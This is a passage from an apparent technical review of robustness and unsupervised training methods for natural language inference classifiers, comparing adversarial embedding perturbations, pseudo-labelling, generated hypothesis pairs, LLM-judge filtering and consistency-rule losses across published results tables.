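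Most of the evidence dates from 2021 to 2023 and concerns models much weaker than today's. The table gives accuracy for BERT-base. Pereira and colleagues trained on MultiNLI and also tested the models, without further training, on HANS and on MedNLI, a set of medical pairs. The results in the third column come from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | MultiNLI (Pereira) | MultiNLI (Wu) | HANS | MedNLI |
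|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5% | 84.3% | 55.4% | 43.2% |
| FreeLB | 85.4% | 85.5% | 62.0% | 56.8% |
| SMART's loss | 85.5% | 85.6% | 62.5% | 58.1% |
| TAT | 86.2% | – | 65.8% | 60.6% |
| CreAT | – | 85.3% | – | – |

SMART's loss did at least as well as FreeLB in every column, so leaving the label out of the attack seems to do little harm. TAT, which uses the label, did better still. All the gains on MultiNLI are modest, though. The large version of BERT scored 86.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as the base version with TAT.

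The improvements on HANS and MedNLI are much larger and harder to explain. HANS has only two labels, so guessing gives 50%, and ordinary BERT was barely above that. A tiny change to the embeddings never turns a training pair into a HANS pair, so the benefit must be indirect. Perhaps a smoother model relies less on a few words that hint at the label. On SNLI, which is closer to the training data, the gain from SMART's loss was only 0.7 points.

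Wu and colleagues list an average of 57.6% on ANLI for ALUM, but they list no matching model trained without it, so the figure doesn't show how much ALUM helped. The large version of DeBERTa, a newer model, reached 68.1% without adversarial training. When Wu and colleagues pre-trained DeBERTa for another 100,000 steps with CreAT, then fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on labelled pairs from ANLI and MultiNLI, the average rose to 69.3%. The comparison doesn't include a DeBERTa model given the same amount of extra pre-training without CreAT, so some of the gain could come from the extra pre-training itself.

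On Adversarial GLUE, the same model's average rose from 59.1% to 61.1% because of gains on sentiment, paraphrase and question-answering tasks. But its inference scores fell from 58.4% to 56.7% on the matched MultiNLI part, from 52.5% to 51.7% on the mismatched part, and from 78.9% to 72.0% on RTE, another entailment dataset.

The results were more favourable for BERT, and this time they included a control. On the matched part of MultiNLI, BERT-base scored 32.6% originally, 27.6% after ordinary extra pre-training (the control) and 36.0% after the same amount of pre-training with CreAT.

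Attacks that replace real words are a harder test of embedding methods. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) attacked models on SICK with TextFooler, which swaps important words for similar ones until the model's answer changes. Accuracy fell from between 86% and 89% to 20.8% for ordinary BERT, 28.1% for FreeLB and 37.2% for projected gradient descent (PGD), a more thorough label-based method. Most attacks therefore still succeeded, although some may have changed the meaning of the text, since such programs often alter the correct label.

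### A cheaper consistency loss in 2026

A 2026 competition system suggests that the KL loss can be useful without an embedding search. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained models to decide whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises, however plausible it sounds. Their program rewrote simple arguments in more complex language, for example changing "All A are B" to "If something is A, then it is B." The loss was the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the two versions.

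A system using the KL loss and one using FreeLB both had a ranking score of 57.53 on the subtask with irrelevant premises mixed in, compared with 45.99 for the plain model. The FreeLB system also used another consistency loss, and both systems included further terms to reduce bias. The KL system needed less computation because FreeLB runs the model several times for each input.

The tie is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. The ranking score drops steeply for small differences in bias, and the underlying accuracies were 99.47% for both methods and 98.95% for the plain model. These figures fit a test set of 190 questions, which would mean that each method got only one more question right than the plain model. On the multilingual subtask, adding the KL loss lowered one system's score from a perfect 100 to 58.05, again apparently because of a single question.

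Unlike embedding changes, the rewritten arguments are real sentences, and they are guaranteed to mean the same as the originals because the program built both from one template. Ordinary captions don't have this guarantee.

### Would random noise do just as well?

Some researchers have questioned whether the search for a worst direction matters. According to Wu and colleagues, two earlier studies, including one by Aghajanyan and colleagues, found that random changes to the embeddings bring similar gains. If so, the search adds computation with little benefit.

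In theory, random noise should be far weaker than adversarial noise. An NLI model outputs three probabilities that add up to one, so only two can vary independently. For very small changes, at most two independent directions in the embedding space therefore affect the prediction. A pair of sentences with 30 tokens has 23,040 embedding numbers in BERT's base version, so a random step barely moves the embeddings in those two directions. On average, it causes at most about 1/11,500 of the divergence caused by the worst step of the same length. Miyato and colleagues likewise point out that a model smoothed with random noise often stays vulnerable in one particular direction. They compared training with random and adversarial noise on images, and *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) treats that comparison as proof that the adversarial direction matters.

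Wu and colleagues ran a direct test on language tasks, with the same training objective for both kinds of change:

| Training | MultiNLI | DREAM | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| Random changes | 84.1% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Adversarial changes | 85.2% | 64.0% | 64.9% |

On MultiNLI, only the adversarial changes helped. The difference between adversarial changes and random noise was small or absent on DREAM, which tests understanding of dialogue, and on AlphaNLI, which tests commonsense reasoning despite its name. Searching for adversarial changes therefore seems worthwhile for inference. But this experiment used the true label as the target, so it doesn't show whether random noise would work just as well in a loss that compares two predictions.

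Aghajanyan and colleagues' R3F method uses that kind of loss. XNLI tests inference in 15 languages after training in English. Pereira and colleagues list average XNLI scores of 80.9% for ordinary training, 81.2% for R3F, 81.4% for its variant R4F and 81.7% for TAT. R3F and R4F, the random methods, achieved between a third and two-thirds of TAT's gain without using the label to choose a direction.

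The settings in these studies give another reason for doubt. Pereira and colleagues let each embedding number change by at most 0.00001, so the total change for a 30-token pair has a length of at most 0.0015. Wu and colleagues allowed a length of 0.1, about 66 times as much. Near zero, the divergence grows with the square of the length, so the smoothness loss should have been over 4,000 times smaller in the first study, all else being equal. Yet SMART's loss improved MultiNLI results by similar amounts, 1.0 points in one study and 1.3 in the other.

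One possible explanation is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If dropout was active, the two predictions would have differed even with identical embeddings, and the loss would have trained the model to make similar predictions despite dropout. A useful control would keep the loss and dropout but set the embedding change to zero.

### Replacing words without labels

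*SCAT* (2023), by Wu and Yeung, applies the label-free approach to actual words. It first makes two versions of a text by replacing some words at random. It then computes a contrastive loss, which is low when the model represents the two versions similarly and other texts differently. The gradient of this loss shows which words affect it most. A masked language model, which predicts hidden words from their context, generates replacements for those words. SCAT removes antonyms, picks at random from the remaining replacements, and trains the model to represent the resulting text like the original.

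On AG News, which involves identifying the topic of news articles, this method raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 16.6% to 45.1%. Accuracy on unaltered articles fell from 95.3% to 92.2%. Replacing the adversarial step with a third random version still gave 44.4% under attack, so most of the benefit did not come from the adversarial step. The method worked best when the researchers froze the pretrained model and trained only a small classifier on top. In one run, fine-tuning the whole model cut accuracy under attack from 43.8% to 21.5%.

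In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2022) instead pick the replacement that most increases the contrastive loss and repeat this several times. On AG News, their label-free training reduced the TextFooler attack's success rate from 87.6% to 80.7%. Adversarial training with labels reduced it much further, to 25.1%, and doing both reduced it to 23.5%.

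Neither study tested natural language inference (NLI). SCAT was tested on two datasets of news and encyclopedia articles sorted by topic, and Meng and colleagues added film and business reviews. An article about football is still about sport after a program changes a few words, but replacing "footbridge" with "bridge" in a premise can turn an entailment into a neutral pair. Excluding antonyms as replacements wouldn't prevent this, because the two words are not opposites. Meng and colleagues also require a replacement to have a similar word vector, but a more general word could easily pass that test. An NLI version would have to use only replacements that mean the same in context, or apply a consistency rule that allows the label to change.

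### What an embedding change cannot represent

Changing an embedding slightly avoids the problem with "footbridge", but only because the altered embedding usually matches no word in the vocabulary, so the result is no longer a sentence. Reaching "bridge" would take a much larger change, and inserting "not" would require an extra token, which can't be added by changing existing embeddings.

Raising $\epsilon$ until the search can reach other words would make the problem worse, because the loss would then train the model to keep its old answer for "bridge", just as copying the old label would. Training for smoothness therefore cannot teach a model to change its answer when the meaning changes.

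The smoothness loss also cannot detect a mistake that persists under small changes. DAM wrongly predicts contradiction for the two sentences about a swimming dog. If that prediction hardly changes when the embeddings change slightly, the loss is close to zero, and where the prediction does change, training pulls it back towards the wrong answer. The swapped pair that exposed this mistake is too far from the original for small changes to reach.

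## Generating new pairs and labelling them automatically

A generator produces a hypothesis for a premise, and a model or program supplies a pseudo-label for the pair. Because every new pair gets its own label, pseudo-labels, unlike a smoothness loss, can teach a model to change its answer after a small edit.

The model under training can label new pairs with almost no extra computation, but when it mislabels a pair, it is then trained on the wrong label. Another option is to give the generator a label to write for and assign that label to the pair it produces, but the pair doesn't always fit the label. Other models, usually larger language models, can label the finished pair, but they also make mistakes, and several of them may make the same one.

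### Labels from rule templates

In *AdvEntuRe*, Kang, Khot and colleagues (2018) generated sentence pairs from templates that each carry a label. For example, replacing "car" with "vehicle" turns "A man is driving the car" into a sentence that the original entails. The templates came from WordNet (a database of relations between words), 24,273 paraphrases in another database, and 12,508 patterns in the SICK dataset. Another template, written by hand, inserts "not" and labels the result a contradiction.

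The two sentences in each of these pairs differ by only a word or so, which often makes the pairs easy. To get harder ones, the program pairs the original premise with the altered hypothesis. It labels the new pair by combining the template's label with the human label on the original pair, using transitivity for entailments and rule 6 for contradictions.

The program also labels five other combinations neutral, and none of those labels is guaranteed to be right. For example, it assumes that if a entails b, and b is neutral towards c, then a is neutral towards c. This fails when a is "The girl plays with a red ball," b is "The girl plays," and c is "The girl plays with a ball," because a entails c.

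The templates also ignore context. WordNet lists "atmosphere" as a synonym of "air", so one generated sentence has a dirt bike rider who "catches some atmosphere" and is labelled as entailed by the original. Negation also causes errors, since not driving a car doesn't entail not driving a vehicle.

Kang and colleagues added three neural generators, each trained to write hypotheses for one label. They then trained the generators against the classifier, a version of DAM, by rewarding them when the classifier's loss went up. This was meant to produce harder examples, but a hypothesis that doesn't fit its label also raises the loss, and the training doesn't check for this.

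The table gives accuracy on SNLI with different shares of the labelled data:

| Training | 1% of labels | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs only | 57.7% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| With templates | 60.5% | 77.1% | 84.4% |
| With fixed neural generators | 58.4% | 75.7% | 84.7% |
| With templates and generators trained against the classifier | 59.3% | 76.0% | 83.3% |

Templates alone beat the full adversarial method at every training set size. With all the labels, neither the templates nor the fixed generators made much difference to accuracy, and the adversarial method lowered it. The templates helped more on SciTail, a smaller dataset of science questions, where they raised accuracy from 74.3% to about 79% with all the labels.

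The clearest gain in robustness was on 201 SNLI test pairs that contain a negation. The "not" template alone raised accuracy on them from 76.6% to 82.7%, which is about 12 more correct answers. A template like this is an easy way to fix a weakness, but somebody has to know about the weakness first.

### Keeping the pairs that two models agree on

Sadat and Caragea (2022), in *Learning to Infer from Unlabeled Data*, start with a small labelled dataset and many premises without hypotheses. They fine-tune one copy of BART, a text-generating model, for each of the three labels, and have each copy write a hypothesis for every premise. Pairing the premises with random sentences doesn't work well, because nearly all the resulting pairs are neutral.

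A BERT classifier trained on the labelled data then predicts a label for each new pair. A pair enters the training set only if the classifier is confident and its prediction matches the label BART generated the pair for. The classifier trains again on the larger set, and the process repeats. In the best version, the classifier trains on the generated pairs first in each round, then on the human-labelled pairs to undo any bias from the generated text. This version also rewords the generated pairs by translating them into another language and back.

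With 6,000 human-labelled pairs from MultiNLI, the method raised the F1 score on matched MultiNLI from 68.8% to 73.0%. A smoothness-style loss on the same kind of generated pairs reached only 69.5%, so the pseudo-labels seem to have helped. The MultiNLI-trained model's score also rose from 61.4% to 66.4% on SNLI, but fell from 60.9% to 54.4% on SICK.

Sadat and Caragea also ran a stress test that other researchers had built around known weaknesses of NLI models. The table gives accuracy for classifiers that started from 6,000 labelled pairs:

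| Test | MultiNLI before | MultiNLI after | SNLI before | SNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 8.0% | 17.7% | 18.4% | 7.1% |
| Numerical reasoning | 29.2% | 30.3% | 28.8% | 34.6% |
| Word overlap | 43.7% | 46.3% | 42.7% | 50.9% |
| Negation | 62.3% | 59.1% | 51.1% | 56.6% |
| Length mismatch | 66.3% | 70.4% | 54.2% | 58.0% |
| Spelling errors | 64.8% | 68.4% | 49.1% | 53.3% |

Most scores rose, but all the antonym scores here are far below the 33% that guessing would give. Antonym scores also fell from 55.3% to 28.9% for models trained on SICK and from 8.5% to 1.3% for models trained on RTE.

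The agreement filter may be partly to blame. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 900 fit the requested label, and the classifier judges 85% of all pairs correctly. If its mistakes split evenly between the two wrong labels, the pairs divide roughly like this:

| | Classifier agrees with the requested label | Classifier disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis fits the label | 765 | 135 |
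| Hypothesis doesn't fit | 8 | 92 |

Keeping only the pairs in the middle column cuts the share of wrong labels from 10% to 1%. But it throws away the 135 correctly labelled pairs that the classifier got wrong, which could have corrected its mistakes. A confidence threshold also removes many of the pairs that the classifier got right but with low confidence. A classifier that misses most contradictions based on antonyms will reject most of the antonym pairs that BART writes, so it will have few chances to learn from them.

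Sadat and Caragea didn't test this explanation. Their method returns rejected pairs to the pool, so a hard pair can still be accepted later if the classifier learns to classify it correctly. The classifier can also learn new topics and wording from pairs it already classifies correctly, which probably explains much of the improvement. Removing the agreement check while keeping the confidence threshold lowered the MultiNLI scores by only about half a point.

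### Training on the model's own answers

The model's own answer can become the label unchecked when there is no generator's instruction to compare it with. Suppose the correct label is neutral, but the model gives entailment a probability of 0.95 and neutral 0.04. If a human labelled the pair neutral, the loss would be 3.2, and training would push the neutral score up by 0.96. If the model's own answer is the label, the loss is only 0.05, and training pushes the entailment score up by 0.05. This push is small, but it is in the wrong direction and recurs every time the pair is used.

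A model trained on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes, which *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calls confirmation bias. Its remedies include putting a minimum number of human-labelled examples in every training batch, and mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels. Even when the model's label is right, the model learns little from it if it was already confident.

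In *Entailment as Robust Self-Learner*, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied self-training with models that had already learned entailment from MultiNLI. They turned other tasks into entailment questions, for example by asking whether a film review entails "The movie is good." The model answered these questions for 2,000 unlabelled examples per task, then trained on its own answers.

Ge and colleagues found that more accurate pseudo-labels don't always produce a better model. Of the four methods they tested, the most accurate pseudo-labels came from one that discarded examples whose label differed from those of similar examples. But on one task, rating Amazon reviews, that method lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 33.3% to 27.2%, while keeping every label raised it to 37.4%. They suggest that discarding uncertain examples made the model overfit the confident ones. These figures come from three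 runs with only 50 unlabelled examples, so they are noisy.

SimPLE tries to correct doubtful labels instead of discarding the examples. It runs the model seven times on each example with dropout active, producing seven labels. It then removes those that look least reliable, given the labels of similar examples, and takes a majority vote among the rest. SimPLE reached 44.1% on the Amazon reviews.

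The next table gives accuracy on RTE and on the altered RTE pairs in Adversarial GLUE:

| Model and test | Before self-training | Own answers | SimPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, RTE | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa, altered RTE | 61.7% | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| DeBERTa, RTE | 84.5% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| DeBERTa, altered RTE | 66.7% | 68.4% | 73.8% |

SimPLE did best in every row, but a DeBERTa model trained on human labels scored 79.0% on the altered pairs. SimPLE's DeBERTa averaged 65.9% across all four Adversarial GLUE tasks, slightly ahead of the 63.8% for the model trained on human labels.

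Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, found that using a classifier's own labels for altered sentences brought limited benefits. They trained a separate labeller to predict whether the label should change, given the original sentence, its label and the altered sentence. In NLI, for example, the label should often change when "The lady has three children" becomes "The lady has many children." With human labels for 10% of the altered sentences, the method improved robustness about as much as labelling all of them by hand. They tested it on film reviews and duplicate questions, so it is unclear how well it would work for NLI.

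### A large dataset labelled by its generator

Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, used a language model to write premises in 38 domains, from recipes to legal documents. A second model, trained on MultiNLI, then wrote a hypothesis and a label for each premise. The resulting dataset, GNLI, has 684,929 pairs.

Three of the researchers labelled 500 of the pairs by hand. The generated label matched the majority label for 80.4% of these pairs, and for 89.5% of the 344 pairs on which all three agreed. Many of the pairs they disagreed on are ambiguous. In one, somebody promises to post a video with the solution once their phone finishes resetting, and the hypothesis is "I've already solved the problem." One researcher chose entailment and two chose neutral.

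GNLI was still useful for training. The large version of T5, an older Google model, scored 45.7% on ANLI after training on GNLI and 40.2% after training on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, its scores were almost equal, at 90.6% and 90.8%. But models usually needed about 300,000 generated pairs to do well. GNLI isn't aimed at any particular model's weaknesses, so many of its pairs probably don't help a given model improve.

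### Training on a model's failures

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, describe a method that generates pairs and keeps only those that the target model gets wrong. The target is RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters that has already trained on SNLI. Each round works as follows:

1. Take a premise and a desired label, and retrieve six labelled SNLI examples with similar premises, two per label.
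2. Show these to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger language model, and ask it for a one-sentence hypothesis with the desired label.
3. Run the target model on the new pair, and discard the pair if the model's answer matches the desired label.
4. Show the remaining pairs to three other language models, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and Qwen3 32B, and keep a pair only if all three choose the desired label.
5. Group the surviving pairs into clusters of similar failures, which might involve negation or numbers, for example.
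6. Let a small neural network, called the policy, choose which clusters to train on.
7. Train the target model on pairs from those clusters mixed with original SNLI pairs, then use the results to update the policy.

The search for similar premises in step 1 combines two scores. The first, with a weight of 0.83, compares embeddings to capture similar meaning. The second, BM25, has a weight of 0.17 and counts shared words, counting rare words more heavily.

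Like the edit search for rule violations, step 3 runs against the current model. Step 4 is important because step 3 can count a correct prediction as a failure when Llama's hypothesis doesn't fit the requested label. In one published example, the premises describe a woman looking towards a valley, and Llama was prompted for a neutral hypothesis. It generated "The woman is looking at something," which is clearly entailed. A good model would predict entailment, and step 3 would keep the pair as a failure.

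This can happen often. In the earlier example with 1,000 hypotheses, step 3 would keep the 227 pairs in the right-hand column, about 40% of which have the wrong label. The judges are meant to remove the mislabelled pairs.

The judges reject many candidates. Llama wrote about 30,000 for each retrieval strategy, and steps 3 and 4 left 6,637 with embedding retrieval and 5,991 with BM25. In a separate comparison, 16,147 pairs passed Gemma alone, 9,312 passed Gemma and Qwen, and 6,438 passed all three, so Phi-4 rejected almost a third of the pairs that the other two had accepted. Requiring agreement makes a wrong label less likely, but only if the judges tend to make different mistakes. It also removes pairs that are correctly labelled but hard enough that one judge gets them wrong.

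The policy in step 6 treats the choice of clusters as a contextual bandit problem, which means choosing between options with uncertain payoffs, given some information about each. For every cluster, it reads statistics such as the size, the target model's average loss and how much the cluster differs from earlier choices. It then outputs a probability of selecting that cluster. After training, the whole selection gets a single reward:

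$$G = \Delta_{\text{rob}} - \beta_f\,\Delta_{\text{forget}} - \beta_c\,\Delta_{\text{cost}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$ is the gain in accuracy on a robustness validation set, $\Delta_{\text{forget}}$ is any loss of accuracy on ordinary validation pairs, and $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ is the share of the data budget used. The two $\beta$ values set the size of the penalties. When the reward exceeds its running average, the update makes similar choices more likely. Every cluster chosen in a round gets the same credit, so it takes several rounds to distinguish the clusters that helped from those that didn't.

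The original SNLI pairs in step 7 are meant to stop the model from forgetting what it had already learned. The best ratio, by the formula in *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), was one original pair to four generated ones. At that ratio, the roughly 6,000 generated pairs would be mixed with only about 1,500 of SNLI's roughly 550,000 training pairs. However, the paper describes this setting once as four generated pairs per original and once as the reverse, so the actual mixture is unclear.

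### How far to trust the results

These are the main results for RoBERTa-base, using both retrieval scores together:

| Test set | Before | After training on GNLI | Failures without judges | Failures with judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.48% | 89.42% | 91.68% | 92.60% |
| ANLI | 75.04% | 77.07% | 78.91% | 80.95% |
| MultiNLI | 54.67% | 57.61% | 70.02% | 71.99% |

The method beat GNLI on all three test sets with about a hundredth as many generated pairs. Most of the improvement came without the judges, which added 0.9 points on SNLI and 2.0 on the other two. With embedding retrieval alone, the judges added less than 0.1 points on MultiNLI.

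This is puzzling, because at least 60% of the pairs in the version without judges would apparently have failed the unanimous vote. If most of those labels were wrong, training on them should have seriously reduced accuracy. Perhaps the vote rejects many correct labels. Using fewer judges didn't help either. Accuracy on SNLI was 91.02% with one judge and 91.49% with two, both slightly below the score with no judges.

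The starting scores are stranger, because RoBERTa-base had trained only on SNLI yet scored 20 points higher on ANLI than on MultiNLI. Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa, by contrast, scored only 31.1% on ANLI. The T5 models trained on GNLI in the results table show the opposite pattern, with 82–92% on MultiNLI and 33–58% on ANLI. In Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, even the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, reached only 73.4% on ANLI after training on ANLI's own data. That is lower than RoBERTa-base's score before any adversarial training.

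The MultiNLI scores look too low as well. After training on GNLI, the smallest T5 scored 82.2% on MultiNLI with 60 million parameters, while RoBERTa-base, with twice as many, scored 57.6%. Kazoom and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used an unusual selection of test pairs or mixed up some of the labels. Either way, their scores on ANLI and MultiNLI shouldn't be compared with anyone else's.

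The 17-point gain on MultiNLI also seems to be an exception. Kazoom and colleagues applied the method to four other models, which started at 62–68% on MultiNLI and gained 4.7 to 4.8 points each. In the same comparison, adding paraphrases to the training data raised RoBERTa-base from 54.7% to 68.4% on MultiNLI. The new method beat paraphrasing by 1.9 points on SNLI, 2.8 on ANLI and 3.6 on MultiNLI, which are more believable estimates of what the targeted pairs add. However, the paraphrase-trained model scores only 50.0% on MultiNLI in the main results, so even this baseline is uncertain.

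Kazoom and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | SNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.60% | 80.95% | 71.99% |
| Random choice of clusters | 89.70% | 76.50% | 66.20% |
| Clusters with the highest loss | 91.02% | 78.45% | 69.68% |
| No clusters | 90.85% | 78.20% | 69.10% |
| No failure filter | 89.15% | 76.90% | 66.50% |
| No retrieved examples | 88.18% | 76.27% | 67.87% |

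There is no good evidence yet that the learned policy improves on training with all the validated failures, because two sets of results are hard to reconcile. The later table suggests that clustering and the policy both matter a great deal, and it gives a score of 90.85% on SNLI without clusters, compared with 92.60% for the full method. But *VAULT* had already reported the full method's three scores, identical to the hundredth of a point, for a pipeline with neither clusters nor a policy.

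Kazoom and colleagues chose the retrieval weight of 0.83 by checking how well the similarity of two premises predicts whether their pairs have the same label. They report a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But SNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, so premise similarity should barely predict this.

RoBERTa-large trained with the method also reached 82.45% accuracy on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, compared with 80.24% for the best earlier system listed. The paper reports no result for the same model without the new training, so the gain from the method itself is unknown.

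### In what sense this is unsupervised

Nobody labels the generated pairs by hand, so the method is unsupervised in the same limited sense as training on broken rules. It still relies on human labels from SNLI, which was used to train the target model and supplies the retrieved examples. The policy's reward also requires validation pairs with known labels.

The bigger difference from rule-based training is that the new information comes from other models. Here, a model with 125 million parameters learns from judges that are up to 250 times larger. This is close to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. It makes sense if the small model will need less compute to run, but the small model can also learn the judges' mistakes. If all three judges label unrelated captions as contradictions, for example, the small model will learn the same error from their unanimous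 votes.

One can separate the effect of the judges' knowledge from that of looking for failures by having the same judges check pairs that the target model may already get right. The version without the failure filter comes close to this test, and it scored 89.15% on SNLI, only 0.7 points above the starting model. If that figure is reliable, the judges' labels helped mainly on pairs that the target model had got wrong, which an agreement filter would have thrown away.

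## How a model can become consistent without becoming right

Unlike a pseudo-label, which gives the model a particular answer to learn, right or wrong, an inconsistency loss only requires several answers to be consistent with each other under a set of rules. The model can meet this requirement without judging the sentences any better, either by no longer giving the answers that the rules restrict or by relying on a shortcut whose answers happen to obey them.

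### Drifting to neutral

The rules cannot even exclude a model that ignores its input. Always answering entailment breaks none of the eight rules, and always answering neutral breaks only self-entailment. Li and colleagues do not train on self-entailment, so all their inconsistency losses are zero for a model that gives every pair a 98% probability of neutral and 1% for each other label. Without labelled data, nothing then prevents the drift to neutral that they warn about. Neutral is probably the most likely outcome because BERT already gives that answer for about 60% of random caption pairs.

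*Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* uses handwritten digits to illustrate the problem. The researchers removed the labels from all the 6s and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. Earlier methods tended to satisfy this rule by no longer classifying any upside-down image as a 9, so the network never learned to recognise a 6. Measuring accuracy on the 6s would reveal this failure, which a count of rule violations would miss.

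Labelled data stops an NLI model from collapsing completely, but its answers can still drift on sentences unlike the labelled ones. The table shows how often BERT broke the rules on random captions after a second round of training on all the labelled data plus one unlabelled source at a time. The figures are averages over three runs. The fourth column is the global violation rate divided by the conditional one, which gives the approximate share of pairs that the model called a contradiction in at least one order.

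| Second round of training | Symmetry, global | Symmetry, conditional | Contradiction in either order | Three-sentence rules, global | Three-sentence rules, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 19.3% | 59.7% | 32% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| Plus swapped training pairs | 6.2% | 28.1% | 22% | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Plus random caption pairs | 1.4% | 26.8% | 5% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Plus random caption triples | 1.1% | 25.5% | 4% | 0.6% | 4.2% |

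From the first row to the last, the global symmetry rate fell to about a seventeenth of its original value, but the conditional rate stayed above a third of its original value. When the final model predicts a contradiction with the sentences in one order, it still gives a different answer in the other order about a quarter of the time.

The swapped training pairs account for most of the fall in the conditional rate. Adding random caption pairs then cut the global rate by more than three-quarters but barely changed the conditional rate. The captions mainly taught the model to predict contradiction less often.

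### Where the improvement came from

Li and colleagues also published full counts for one run on 100,000 caption pairs, comparing ordinary BERT with a model trained on all three unlabelled sources:

| Answers in the two orders | Ordinary BERT | Trained with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction in both | 10,712 | 4,025 |
| Contradiction in one only (a violation) | 16,091 | 1,302 |
| Neutral in both | 39,231 | 73,425 |
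| Entailment in both | 4,649 | 2,036 |
| Entailment in one, neutral in the other | 29,317 | 19,212 |

The first two rows add up to the number of pairs that the model called a contradiction in at least one order. This total fell from 26,803 to 5,327, and the share of these pairs that broke symmetry fell from 60% to 24%.

If this share had stayed at 60%, the 5,327 remaining pairs would have included about 3,200 violations, and the global rate would still have fallen from 16.1% to 3.2%. It actually fell to 1.3%, so most of the improvement came from predicting fewer contradictions.

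The exact split depends on which change is counted first. If the model had predicted as many contradictions as before but broken symmetry on only 24% of them, the global rate would have been 6.6%. It is fairer to treat the changes as factors. Predicting fewer contradictions reduced violations by a factor of 5.0, and better agreement between the two sentence orders reduced them by a further factor of 2.5.

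The first row of the table is more worrying. Ordinary BERT called 10,712 pairs contradictions in both orders, and training reduced that number by 62%, even though these pairs already obeyed symmetry. Fixing violations on other pairs by removing the unmatched contradictions would have left the number unchanged, and adding the missing contradictions would have increased it.

Even the lower conditional rate is not clear evidence of better judgement. A model that predicts contradiction less often probably keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and those may already have been the most symmetric. The remaining pairs would then look more consistent even if the model had learned nothing about contradiction.

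The separate figures for the three-sentence rules, from the same kind of comparison, fit this explanation:

| Rule | Global rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5. E, E gives E | 0.7% → 0.2% | 16.0% → 15.1% |
| 6. E, C gives C | 1.8% → 0.2% | 49.6% → 46.5% |
| 7. N, E rules out C | 1.2% → 0.2% | 9.0% → 1.8% |
| 8. N, C rules out E | 1.0% → 0.1% | 9.3% → 4.8% |

Rules 7 and 8 only forbid one answer for the last pair, so a neutral answer always satisfies them, and their conditional rates fell a lot. Rules 5 and 6 require entailment or contradiction for the last pair, so a neutral answer breaks them, and their conditional rates hardly moved. The global rates for rules 5 and 6 fell because the "if" part held less often. For rule 6, it held for about 3,600 of the 100,000 groups before training and only about 400 afterwards. The pooled conditional rate, which fell from 15.2% to 4.2%, doesn't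 show these differences between the rules.

### Were the new neutral answers correct?

Li and colleagues expected more neutral answers because they built the pairs from randomly chosen captions, and most such pairs should be neutral. They also note that accuracy on the labelled test sets did not fall.

About two-thirds of the test pairs are not neutral, so a model that had drifted towards neutral everywhere would have lost a lot of accuracy. The drift must have been mostly limited to pairs unlike those in the test sets.

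But the same limit makes the test sets a poor check on the captions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that about 7,000 neutral test pairs cannot represent the nearly endless variety of neutral pairs in the real world. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) points out that the neutral label covers both unrelated sentences and hypotheses that add details to the premise. SNLI's workers often wrote the second kind, and a model can do well on those while still being wrong about unrelated captions.

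Most random caption pairs are neutral if the two captions may describe different photos. Under SNLI's same-scene convention, both captions describe one photo, so unrelated captions count as contradictions, like the train station and skateboard captions in Minervini and Riedel's test set. By that standard, many of ordinary BERT's contradiction predictions were correct, and the training on captions removed them.

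The fall in entailments is easier to defend. Ordinary BERT predicted that the first caption entailed the second for 20,848 of the 100,000 pairs, and the rule-trained model did so for 11,645. Captions on the same topic sometimes entail each other, but it is hard to believe that a fifth of random pairs do under either convention.

The drift probably made the model better for someone who wants unrelated sentences to count as neutral and worse for someone who wants SNLI's labels. Li and colleagues did not label the captions, so their results cannot confirm this. Hand-labelling a few hundred of the pairs where the model changed its answer would do much to settle this.

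### Shortcuts that obey the rules

The other failure can occur without any change in how often the model gives each label. For example, a classifier might measure word overlap by dividing the number of distinct words two sentences share by the number of distinct words across both. It predicts entailment if the overlap is at least 0.5, contradiction if it is below 0.1, and neutral otherwise.

Swapping the sentences does not change their overlap, so this classifier gives the same label in both orders and satisfies symmetry and rules 3 and 4. It also satisfies self-entailment, because a sentence's overlap with itself is 1. It therefore satisfies all of the first four rules from 2018, yet it predicts that "The dog chased the man" entails "The man chased the dog."

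A symmetric shortcut like this would often give the correct label. The cosine similarity between two sentences' embeddings is the same whichever sentence comes first. *Focus On Facts* (2026) reports that, for an ordinary embedding model on SNLI's test pairs, this similarity averaged 0.52 for entailments, 0.43 for neutral pairs and 0.30 for contradictions.

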